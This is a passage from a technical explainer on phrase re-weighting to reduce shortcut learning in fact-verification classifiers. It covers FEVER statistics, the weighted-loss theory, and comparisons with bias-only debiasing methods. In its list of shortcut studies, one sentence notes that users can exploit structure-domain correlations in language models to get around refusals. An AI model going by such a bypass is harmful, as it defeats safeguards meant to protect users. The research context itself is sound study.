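A phrase that occurs with only one label has b = 1 whatever the weights, because its numerator and denominator are the same sum. For a phrase that occurs with two of FEVER's three labels, b can't get below 1/2. Phrases with a single label are common, because many n-grams occur only once in a dataset. They add a constant to the objective, so they don't affect the weights, but the weights do affect how much they count as evidence for their label. If one of the SUPPORTS claims in the one-phrase example contains a name that occurs nowhere else, that name counts four times as evidence for SUPPORTS after re-weighting.

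Serrano and colleagues avoided most of this problem by considering only words that occur in at least 100 samples. They had to drop only three of these words because a label was missing: "recess" in SNLI, and "gobi" and "weakest" in QQP.

A minimum frequency also helps because the objective counts every phrase equally, however rare. Balancing the labels of a phrase that appears in 1,000 claims, split 800 to 200, lowers the sum by 0.3, the same amount as for a phrase in ten claims, split 8 to 2. But it requires an additional weight of 3 on each of 200 claims instead of two, so the norm of the additional weights is 42.4 instead of 4.24. The penalty therefore discourages balancing frequent phrases more than rare ones, although frequent phrases matter most to the training loss. LMI gives more weight to frequent phrases, and multiplying each phrase's term in the sum by its frequency would make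 the objective do the same.

The objective also doesn't constrain combinations of phrases. In the last row of the two-phrase example, "did not" and "at least" both have a share of 0.5. But the only claim that contains both is labelled SUPPORTS, so a model can still learn that the pair predicts the label. When Serrano and colleagues balanced single words in SNLI, the average gap for 200 randomly chosen bigrams rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

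Balancing bigrams is safer in this respect because it largely balances single words too. Nearly every occurrence of "not" begins exactly one bigram, so if all the bigrams that begin with "not" are evenly spread across the labels, "not" is also close to evenly spread. Balancing bigrams does not constrain longer combinations or phrases that are not adjacent in the claim.

Finally, the target of 1/k for every label does not depend on how common each label is. FEVER's training set is unbalanced, so for a phrase unrelated to the label to have equal total weight under every label, REFUTES claims containing it need on average 2.7 times the weight of SUPPORTS claims, and NOT ENOUGH INFO claims 2.2 times. Most claims contain such phrases, so the objective raises the total weight of the two rarer labels even where no phrase is correlated with the label. A target of independence between phrase and label,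 such as Kamiran and Calders chose for their earlier weights, would leave the class balance unchanged.

Later methods control the class balance in a separate step. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) rescales the weights within each class so that every class has the same total, and gives the original class proportions as an alternative. The same step would work after phrase re-weighting. Multiplying all SUPPORTS weights by one constant and all REFUTES weights by another shifts the label shares of all phrases that are evenly spread across the labels in the same way, so none of these phrases becomes more informative than the others.

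### The weights on FEVER

Schuster and colleagues computed the weights on FEVER's training set with all three labels. They report the result for the ten bigrams with the highest LMI for REFUTES (LMI in millionths):

| Bigram | Share in REFUTES, before | Share in REFUTES, after | LMI, before | LMI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1,478 | 144 |
| yet to | 0.90 | 0.33 | 721 | 30 |
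| does not | 0.78 | 0.35 | 680 | 67 |
| refused to | 0.87 | 0.35 | 638 | 55 |
| failed to | 0.88 | 0.33 | 613 | 31 |
| only ever | 0.86 | 0.31 | 526 | 9 |
| incapable being | 0.89 | 0.33 | 511 | 32 |
| to be | 0.50 | 0.30 | 438 | 8 |
| unable to | 0.88 | 0.32 | 369 | 10 |
| not have | 0.78 | 0.35 | 352 | 41 |

All ten shares end up within about three points of one third. The penalty was evidently weak enough for the optimiser to balance even the most frequent give-away phrases. Schuster and colleagues give no average over the whole vocabulary, so the table does not show how well the weights balance the many thousands of other phrases.

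The class balance after re-weighting can also be estimated from the LMI values. A phrase's LMI is positive only if the share of its occurrences in REFUTES claims is higher than the overall share of REFUTES. For "to be", the weighted share is 0.30 and the LMI is barely above zero, so REFUTES must make up just under 30% of all weighted phrase occurrences. Before re-weighting, 20% of the training claims were REFUTES, so the weights have moved the class balance most of the way to equal thirds. "Did not" is still slightly informative after re-weighting, since a claim that contains it is about 1.2 times as likely to be REFUTES as the average claim, compared with about four times before.

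For two phrases, the conference slides of Schuster and colleagues give the shares of all three labels:

| Phrase | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | SUPPORTS | 11% | 29% |
| did not | REFUTES | 83% | 35% |
| did not | NOT ENOUGH INFO | 6% | 36% |
| at least one | SUPPORTS | 90% | 37% |
| at least one | REFUTES | 2% | 26% |
| at least one | NOT ENOUGH INFO | 8% | 37% |

For "at least one", the largest share is close to its target, but another label's share is still below its target. The Symmetric test set has only SUPPORTS and REFUTES labels. Among claims with those two labels, 59% of the weight for "at least one" is still on SUPPORTS, down from an original 98%, and 55% of the weight for "did not" is on REFUTES, down from 88%.

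For the shares of "at least one" to move from 90% SUPPORTS and 2% REFUTES to 37% and 26%, the REFUTES claims that contain it must have on average about 32 times the weight of the SUPPORTS claims that contain it. Because the 2% is rounded, the true ratio could be from about 25 to 42. No claim has a weight below 1, so these few REFUTES claims have an average weight of at least 25. By the same calculation, the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims that contain "did not" have about 14 times the weight of the REFUTES claims that contain it.

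Weights this large make the labels of a few claims very important. If an annotator mislabelled a SUPPORTS claim containing "at least one" as REFUTES, the error may count thirty times. Only the norm penalty limits these weights, and it applies to them all together, with no maximum for any one claim. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* adds a clipping threshold, chosen on validation data from candidates between 2 and 20.

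### Settings needed to reproduce the weights

Computing the weights also requires the value of λ, the lengths of the n-grams in V and a method of minimising the objective, none of which the paper specifies. Its tables list bigrams, but Schuster and colleagues say they chose these because they are easier to understand, and the formulas allow n-grams of any length. The instructions that Schuster, Shah and colleagues published with their code explain how to turn on the weighted loss with the `weighted_loss` option, but also omit the three settings.

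The choice of solver can affect the result. The objective isn't convex, so a solver may stop at weights that no small change improves, even if better ones exist elsewhere. The objective also has a sharp corner wherever two labels tie for the largest share, and the method is designed to produce these ties. Standard gradient methods tend to jump back and forth across such corners, so the step size and stopping rule can also matter.

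Text preparation determines which claims count as containing the same phrase. The top bigrams include "incapable being" and "won award", so Schuster and colleagues seem to have dropped some short words, such as "of" and "an", before counting. The training data they released includes only claims that can be checked with a single evidence sentence, so weights computed on it may differ from those computed on all 145,449 training claims.

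Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, applied both formulas to tweets, again with an unsquared norm. They specified bigrams, kept all short words and removed punctuation, user names and links. They computed weights for the validation set as well as the training set. They did not state λ or the solver in their description of the re-weighting.

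The classes in Mozafari and colleagues' data are much more imbalanced than those in FEVER. In one of their two datasets, 77% of the tweets are labelled Offensive, 17% Neither and 6% Hate. To spread a phrase unrelated to the label evenly across the three classes, Hate tweets would need about 13 times the weight of Offensive ones. Mozafari and colleagues chose not to oversample or undersample because they wanted the data to be "as realistic as possible", but an objective that pushes the label distribution of every phrase towards equal thirds changes the class balance much as resampling would.

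## How the weighted loss changes what a model learns

The weights affect training only through the loss, in which Schuster and colleagues multiply each sample's term by 1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾. BERT and most other text classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The weighted loss is then

−Σᵢ (1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾) · log p(y⁽ⁱ⁾ | x⁽ⁱ⁾)

Training lowers this sum by gradient descent. At each step the optimiser computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A claim with a weight of 4 contributes four times as much to the gradient as it would without the weight.

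### One phrase and one score

Take again the ten claims with "did not", eight of them REFUTES and two SUPPORTS. Suppose a model has only one parameter, a score z for the phrase, and gives REFUTES the probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 0 it treats the phrase as uninformative, since p = 0.5. If both SUPPORTS claims have the additional weight α, the loss and its gradient are

loss = −8 log p − 2(1 + α) log(1 − p)

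gradient = −8(1 − p) + 2(1 + α)p

Without weights, the gradient at z = 0 is −4 + 1 = −3, so the optimiser raises z. The gradient reaches zero at p = 0.8, where z = ln 4, or about 1.39. With α = 3, the gradient at z = 0 is −4 + 4 = 0, and the phrase never acquires a score. The middle row uses the weight that the optimiser chose earlier for λ = 0.07:

| α on each SUPPORTS claim | Gradient at z = 0 | Final z | Final probability of REFUTES |
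|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 1.36 | −1.64 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The model's final probability for REFUTES always equals the weighted share of REFUTES among the claims with the phrase, whether there are two labels or three. On FEVER, a model that saw only "did not" would learn to give REFUTES a probability of 35% with re-weighting, instead of 83% without it.

Training with α = 3 minimises the same loss as training on 16 claims, with four copies of each SUPPORTS claim. More generally, weighting samples from a distribution P by the ratio Q/P gives the same average loss as drawing samples from Q. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Phrase re-weighting is therefore equivalent to training on a different distribution, in which claim phrases are weak predictors of the label.

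But the copies contain no new information. The ten weighted claims have an effective sample size of only 6.4, calculated as the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. The total weight also rises from 10 to 16, which makes plain gradient descent take larger steps unless the developer rescales the weights.

### The phrase together with the evidence

Re-weighting leaves "did not" in the model's input. To see what the model can still learn, we can add a second parameter, v, which multiplies a reading of the evidence, e. The value of e is +1 if the evidence reports the event that the claim denies, and −1 if it confirms the denial. The score for REFUTES is now z + v·e. All eight REFUTES claims have e = +1, and both SUPPORTS claims have e = −1.

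At the start of unweighted training, the gradient is −3 for z (the phrase alone) and −5 for v (the phrase combined with the evidence), so the model learns both the shortcut and the task. With α = 3, the gradient is 0 for z and −8 for v, because the two labels' contributions cancel for the phrase alone but add up for the combination. The correct label depends on this combination, since removing "did not" from the claim would reverse the label for the same evidence.

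### Why the effect can fade

The model with one score gives all ten claims the same answer, so it can't fit them all. Adding the evidence as an input lets the model fit all ten, and once it does, the weights start to have less influence.

Call a sample's score in favour of its correct label its margin, m. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, and the weighted loss is

(1 + α)e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln(1 + α))

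A weight of 4 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 4, about 1.4. Even a weight of 32, the average ratio needed for "at least one" on FEVER, lowers it by only 3.5. If the data are separable, meaning that some parameters classify every training sample correctly, the optimiser can keep reducing the loss by making all the scores larger. The margins then grow without limit, and these fixed amounts become negligible. A linear model approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest samples. This boundary depends on where the samples are, not on their weights.

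Whether the fading does harm depends on which features the maximum-margin solution uses. In the example with evidence, z in the unweighted model levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, while v keeps growing. The phrase's share of the score therefore shrinks towards zero, and training for long enough removes the shortcut even without re-weighting.

Now suppose that the model can't read the evidence but can recognise each of the ten claims by its other words, with a separate memory score for each. In the maximum-margin solution, the scores are proportional to 6 for "did not", 5 for the memory of each REFUTES claim and 17 for the memory of each SUPPORTS claim. The phrase's score helps with the eight REFUTES claims, and the model uses memory to override it for the two SUPPORTS claims. The model will label any new claim with "did not" as REFUTES, whatever weights the samples had in training. With α =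 3, the gradient for the phrase is still zero at first. But as the model memorises the two heavily weighted claims, their errors shrink and no longer offset those of the other eight, so the phrase's score rises.

A real classifier can both read evidence and memorise claims, so the theorem alone does not predict which solution long training will favour.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

The theorem about linear models led Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, to ask whether weights also lose their effect in the non-linear networks used in practice. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained it for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, from each of nine random starting points, and mainly measured the share of test images that it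 classified as dogs.

Early in training this share followed the weights, but by the end it had no clear relation to them for most ratios. Networks trained with different weights also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the random starts for a single weighting. The 82% is slightly inflated because Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over the nine starts for each weighting, which removes some random variation. Still, the choice of weights seems to have mattered little more than the choice of starting point.

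The effect of the weights began to fade long after the network had reached perfect accuracy on the training images. It also faded when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. The true classes were then no longer separable, but the network could memorise the wrong labels, which was enough to cancel most of the weights' effect.

Three common training techniques gave different results:

- L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, preserved part of the effect. The penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit.
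- Dropout, which switches off random units during training (half of them in this case), did not preserve the effect. It doesn't penalise large scores.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, preserved some effect in a residual network even after 1,000 epochs. The effect vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation, but they could not establish the mechanism.

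With L2 regularization, the effect of a sample's weight depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers usually choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose the weights and the penalty strength together.

They also fine-tuned BERT on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), where the task is to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The share of pairs it classified as paraphrases again depended on the weights at first and converged later. With the more extreme weights, the share took over 100 epochs to stabilise, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

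These experiments used one weight per class and did not test phrases or other shortcuts. They show that a network that fits its training data can become insensitive to the weights, but not whether it starts relying on a shortcut again after the weights had suppressed it.

### When weights keep their effect

Later theory explains much of this pattern. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that on separable data, a linear model approaches the maximum-margin solution at a rate of 1/log t after t steps, with or without weights. This is so slow that halving the bound on the remaining distance requires squaring the number of steps. Weights change only a constant in the bound, and that constant is smaller when the samples closest to the boundary are heavily weighted. Weights can therefore make a considerable difference over any realistic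 length of training, even though they don't change the solution the model eventually approaches.

Xu and colleagues found that the weights have a permanent effect when a linear model can't separate the data, because the model must then trade errors on some samples against errors on others. The one-score model is an example, since the weighted share of each label determines its final prediction. Early stopping and strong regularisation also preserve the effect, because both can keep a model from fitting the training data completely.

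*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result to methods that change the weights during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) The paper proved that linear models and very wide neural networks end up close to the unweighted solution if training continues long enough. An L2 penalty helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. In a demonstration with six images of digits, the weighted and unweighted models reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10 they reached different solutions, but the training loss no longer fell to zero.

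The proofs leave two ways to make the weights matter, and one is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss is 1/m², where m is the margin, a weight of 4 gives 4/m² = 1/(m/2)². The weight halves the effective margin, however large the margin is. Under an exponential loss, it only subtracts a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as the margin grows.

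Re-weighting can also work if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 samples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40, the large classes from the small ones by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends at the same solution with or without weights, and the weights only remove the delay in learning rare classes.

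Claims that contradict a give-away phrase are similar to the rare classes in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's study. Unweighted training first fits the many claims that follow the phrase, and the weights should let the model learn from the exceptions at the same time. This is an analogy, because the study examined imbalance between classes, not between phrases.

### How large the weights should be

Even when weights have an effect, the weights that balance the data exactly may not give the best model. Recent work on last-layer retraining, which refits only the final linear layer of a trained network, gives reasons to use both larger and smaller weights than these.

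Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, looked for the weight that minimises the error on the worse of two classes. If π is the share of the rare class, r = (1 − π)/π the ratio of the class sizes and δ the number of parameters per sample, the optimal weight for the rare class is

r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

If the rare class makes up 20% of the samples and the model has one parameter for every five samples, the rare class needs a weight of 7 to equalise the two classes' error rates, although a weight of 4 would balance the classes. No finite weight equalises the error rates if the number of parameters per sample exceeds twice the rare class's share of the data. The formula for this weight holds for squared loss and normally distributed features, but Stromberg and colleagues also found in image experiments that the best weight grew as the number of samples fell.

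Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, reached the opposite recommendation by minimising the average loss over groups. Large weights make a model depend heavily on the details of a few samples, and with limited data the resulting variance can outweigh the benefit of a balanced distribution. Their linear regression example also has a 20% minority, with one coefficient for every five samples. If the noise variance equals the squared difference between the groups, the best weight ratio in this example is 2 instead of 4.

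The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks and goals. For phrase re-weighting, they imply that λ, which limits the weights, should depend on the model and on what the developer wants to improve, whereas Schuster and colleagues' weights depend on neither.

Holstege and colleagues also learned group weights by measuring the loss on held-out data. They compared these with the standard weights in 15 combinations of method and dataset, including BERT on the MultiNLI inference data. The learned weights improved performance on the optimised measure significantly, at a lenient 10% level, in 12 of the 15 combinations, and by more than 1% in five. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training sample affects the final model, again for last-layer retraining, and notes that weights usually need sufficient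 regularisation to have an effect. Both approaches produce weights that are specific to one model, unlike those in phrase re-weighting.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* penalises departures from a chosen base distribution. A single parameter controls how much the weights concentrate on a few samples, much as λ does in phrase re-weighting.

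### BERT after three epochs

Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, and Mozafari and colleagues did the same on tweets. Byrd and Lipton's weights still had a clear effect on MRPC after three epochs, so the theorems about unlimited training give no reason to expect that phrase re-weighting failed. On FEVER, the re-weighted BERT differed in accuracy from the unweighted one.

The number of epochs is an imperfect guide, though, because FEVER is much larger than MRPC and three epochs on it involve many more parameter updates. The effect of the weights depends on how well the model already fits the heavily weighted claims, since a sample's contribution to the gradient is its weight times the model's remaining error. If a claim has weight 25 and BERT gives its correct label a probability of 99%, the claim contributes 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. This is half as much as an unweighted claim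 whose correct label has a probability of 50%. Schuster and colleagues don't report the training loss on heavily weighted claims, so it is unclear how close their models came to fitting them this well.

A later experiment with BERT suggests that longer training could undo the benefit. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, where the suspect feature is any mention of certain demographic groups. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, so the researchers gave the toxic ones proportionally more weight. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and feature where the model does worst, collapsed during training and ended up no better than without weights.

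LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the small group of samples that are rare in both label and feature. Well-chosen early stopping appeared to prevent it. They weighted classes, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but phrase re-weighting also puts its largest weights on small sets of exceptions. Anyone who repeats phrase re-weighting should treat the number of epochs as part of the method and measure the model's reliance on the phrases after each epoch.

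### Large language models

Recent experiments show that language models still learn such shortcuts during fine-tuning. The most detailed one for phrases uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews, one name into positive reviews and another into negative ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points on test reviews containing the name associated with the opposite label. When they appeared in 1%, the model misclassified all such test reviews.

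When each name appeared in 0.1% of reviews, or about 25, even a name that matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points on reviews that contradicted the correlation. The phrase "did not" is similarly uneven across labels in FEVER and far more frequent. Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the shortcut to particular attention heads, the components that move information between words. These heads responded to the name and shifted the prediction before the model had processed the whole review.

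For larger and newer models the evidence concerns other kinds of shortcut:

- In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), the correct answer was option C in 75% of the multiple-choice questions used for fine-tuning. About 70% of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with roughly 30% for the original model. The training method was Coconut, in which a model reasons in vectors instead of words.
- *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, and that users can exploit this to get around refusals. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative, because their training data are not public, and the study didn't cover reasoning models.
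- Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three fine-tuning methods on data with 10% or 90% spurious samples. Performance often fell at the higher level, but not always, and no method was best in every task.

No published study appears to have tested phrase-balancing weights on a full-size language model, but there is a theoretical reason to think they could work. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the change that fine-tuning makes to a model as proportional to the sum of each sample's gradient, and assumes that each gradient has a shortcut part and a task part. If so, weights that make the shortcut parts cancel would leave the task parts, as in the example with "did not" and the evidence. But weights that balance phrase counts would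 do this only if every occurrence of a phrase had about the same effect on the gradient.

Studies of other weighting methods show that sample weights do affect the fine-tuning of language models. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), a paper on selecting useful training data, weights improved the results of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, once their calculation accounted for the optimiser. When the method could also assign negative weights, training diverged or collapsed. Phrase re-weighting never assigns negative weights, since all its weights are at least 1. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, with weights, training on deliberately corrupted mathematical solutions worked almost as well as training on the originals. However, the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated weights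 can destabilise training or overemphasise narrow signals.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt to use weights against shortcuts. The method lowers a sample's weight if its gradient points away from the one that would improve results on held-out data, or if it comes mainly from the final answer rather than the reasoning steps. It also removes suspect parts of the gradient. In one task, the model must decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but in 70% of the training samples the label depends only on whether the first number is at least 5.

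Cao and colleagues report better robustness than with ordinary training, but their model has only 3.2 million parameters and all three tasks are artificial. Unlike phrase re-weighting, their method needs held-out samples that follow the true rule.

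## What re-weighting does to accuracy

Schuster and colleagues tested phrase re-weighting on FEVER's development data, where certain phrases still predict the label, and on their Symmetric test set, where those phrases don't.

### The Symmetric test set

To build the test set, they started with 239 pairs of claims and evidence from FEVER, 99 labelled SUPPORTS and 140 labelled REFUTES. For each one they wrote a second pair by hand, with the same label but a contrary fact. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more pairs with the opposite label. One of the originals is about the basketball player Magic Johnson:

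| Claim | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | REFUTES (original pair) | SUPPORTS |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |

The full set has 956 pairs, and every n-gram in the claims or the evidence occurs equally often with both labels. Schuster and colleagues left out NOT ENOUGH INFO because such pairs are easy to generate. Two annotators labelled a random 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.88. A perfect model should therefore score around 94% or higher.

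Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, used the set to check that a classifier fails on it when given no evidence. Their classifier was given 316 claims and reached an AUC of 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. With randomly shuffled labels, 95% of the results fell between 0.419 and 0.579, so the check would have missed a weak signal.

Schuster and colleagues drew the originals from pairs that NSMN, the leading FEVER system, had classified correctly. Their results exclude the originals because they wanted to measure how far accuracy falls on the new pairs. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 717 pairs in the version it used, 379 SUPPORTS and 338 REFUTES, which matches the counts left when the originals are removed.

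Leaving them out has a side effect. Each newly written claim still occurs with both labels, but each original claim now occurs only with the opposite of its original label. Suppose a model ignores the evidence, always answers SUPPORTS or REFUTES, and would get a share a of the original pairs right. On the 717 pairs it scores

(2 − a) / 3

A model that relies only on the phrases scores 40% on the 717 pairs if the phrases lead it to the right answer for 80% of the originals. If it has learned to associate the phrases with the opposite labels, and so is right for only 20% of the originals, it scores 60%. A correction that goes too far can therefore raise accuracy on the 717 pairs, whereas both models would score 50% on all 956 pairs.

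The set also tests more than a model's reliance on phrases. Much of the handwritten evidence is false and may contradict what a model learned in pre-training. A model pre-trained on Wikipedia, for example, may have learned that Johnson played for the Lakers. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, class such claim-evidence pairs as attacks that confuse models trained only on truthful data. Some errors may come from this conflict, which re-weighting does not resolve.

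### Results with and without the weights

Schuster and colleagues compared models on the new pairs and on the SUPPORTS and REFUTES pairs of the development set (accuracy in %):

| Model | Symmetric, unweighted | Symmetric, re-weighted | Development, unweighted | Development, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.3 | 61.6 | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| ESIM | 55.9 | 59.3 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| NSMN | 58.7 | – | 81.8 | – |

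All three models lose more than 20 points of accuracy on the Symmetric pairs. Re-weighting recovers 3.3 points for BERT and 3.4 for ESIM, or about 24 pairs each. A difference this small could be due to chance in a single training run, so Schuster and colleagues later trained BERT with five different random seeds, using a newer version of the software. Mean accuracy on the Symmetric pairs rose from 57.46% to 61.62%, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.2, a gain too large to be explained by the seeds.

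The variation across seeds does not include the uncertainty from having so few test pairs. An accuracy of 60% on 717 independent pairs would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, and these pairs are not independent, since they come in groups of three. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain by a point or two. Re-weighting closes about a seventh of the accuracy gap between the two test sets.

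### The cost on ordinary data

In-distribution accuracy, the accuracy on data with the same phrase-label correlations as the training data, should fall when a model stops using those correlations. The phrases predict the correct label more often than not in the development set, so they help whenever the model misreads the evidence. Schuster and colleagues explained the drops in accuracy in their original results this way.

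BERT's drop in accuracy did not recur in the five-seed rerun, where development accuracy was 85.85% without the weights and 85.95% with them. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, also trained each model five times and found a drop from 85.8% to 85.5%. Re-weighting therefore seems to lower BERT's accuracy by a few tenths of a point at most, and the 1.6-point drop in the original paper looks like an outlier.

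ESIM lost 4.8 points to gain 3.4, and nobody seems to have repeated that experiment. It is plausible that a weaker model loses more, because it has fewer other features to use once it stops relying on the phrases. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020) found the same pattern in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, using a different correction on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. BERT lost one point of in-distribution accuracy, and the older InferSent lost more than ten.

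The development result has a second possible explanation, because the weights also even out the classes. When an unweighted model has low confidence, it should favour SUPPORTS, the most common label in training. This lowers accuracy on both test sets, which have roughly equal numbers of SUPPORTS and REFUTES pairs. Evening out the classes could therefore raise accuracy on both sets even without reducing the model's reliance on phrases. That could account for part of the gain on the Symmetric pairs and hide part of the accuracy lost on the development set.

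The four-point change in accuracy combines the effects of balancing phrases and balancing classes. Training BERT with one weight per class, inversely proportional to the size of the class, would separate the two effects, but Schuster and colleagues report no such run.

### Weighting by a bias-only model

Other researchers use a second model to find the shortcuts. This bias-only model learns to predict the label from the suspect features alone, which on FEVER means from the claim without the evidence. If it gives the correct label of a training sample a high probability, the sample probably contains a shortcut, and the main model should learn less from it. After training, the developers discard the bias-only model and use the main model.

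Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed two ways of doing this. Let bᵢ be the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label of sample i, and mᵢ the probability that the main model gives to it. Debiased focal loss turns bᵢ directly into a sample weight:

loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ (1 − bᵢ)^γ · log mᵢ

When γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger γ reduces the weight of easily guessed samples more. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 throughout their main experiments.

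A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label k and rescales the products to add up to 1:

cₖ = bₖ · mₖ / Σⱼ bⱼ · mⱼ

The loss is the negative logarithm of c for the correct label. When the bias-only model gives that label nearly all the probability, c is close to 1 whatever the main model predicts, so the main model learns almost nothing from the sample. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy when the bias-only model gives all labels the same probability.

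The ten claims with "did not", eight REFUTES and two SUPPORTS, show how these methods compare with phrase weights. Assume a bias-only model that gives REFUTES a probability of 0.8 for all ten, and a main model that sees only the phrase:

| Method | Weight of a REFUTES claim | Weight of a SUPPORTS claim | Main model's final probability of REFUTES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
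| Phrase re-weighting, α = 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Product of experts | 0.4 at first | 1.6 at first | 0.50 |

The weights for the product of experts show how its gradient compares with the ordinary one when the main model starts out predicting 0.5, and they change as that model learns. Three of the corrections produce the same even split. Focal loss with γ = 2 overcorrects, so the model learns that "did not" is a sign of SUPPORTS.

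A product of experts can also overcorrect if the bias-only model is overconfident. Suppose the bias-only model gives REFUTES a probability of 0.95 when the true share is 0.8. The product then fits the data only if the main model's probability for REFUTES falls to about 0.17. Phrase re-weighting avoids this because it uses counts instead of a second model's confidence.

### How the methods compare on FEVER

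Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER with both methods. As the bias-only model they used a small classifier that saw only the claim. They also tested RUBi, a method from visual question answering that masks the main model's predictions with those of a bias-only model:

| Method | Development | Symmetric | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.99 | 56.49 | – |
| RUBi | 86.23 | 57.60 | 1.1 |
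| Phrase re-weighting | 84.6 | 61.6 | 5.1 |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.07 | 64.02 | 7.5 |
| Product of experts | 86.46 | 66.25 | 9.8 |

The row for phrase re-weighting repeats Schuster and colleagues' original result, but its gain of 5.1 points is measured against Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' own baseline of 56.49%. The original gain was 3.3 points over a baseline of 58.3%. Because the re-weighted model and the 56.49% baseline come from different experiments, neither the 5.1-point gain nor the product of experts' lead over re-weighting is a controlled comparison. The in-distribution figures have the same problem. Re-weighting appears to lower accuracy by 1.4 points here, but the rerun found no loss.

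Utama and colleagues made the controlled comparison, with five runs of each method on the same BERT model:

| Method | Development | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Phrase re-weighting (bigrams) | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

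Learned-mixin is a product of experts in which the main model also learns how much to rely on the bias-only model. Confidence regularisation is Utama and colleagues' own method. Phrase re-weighting matches the product of experts on version 1 of the Symmetric set and scores one point higher on version 2. It lowers development accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the product of experts. The differences on the Symmetric sets are within about one standard deviation, so they do not show which method is better, but the large lead in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' table does not appear here.

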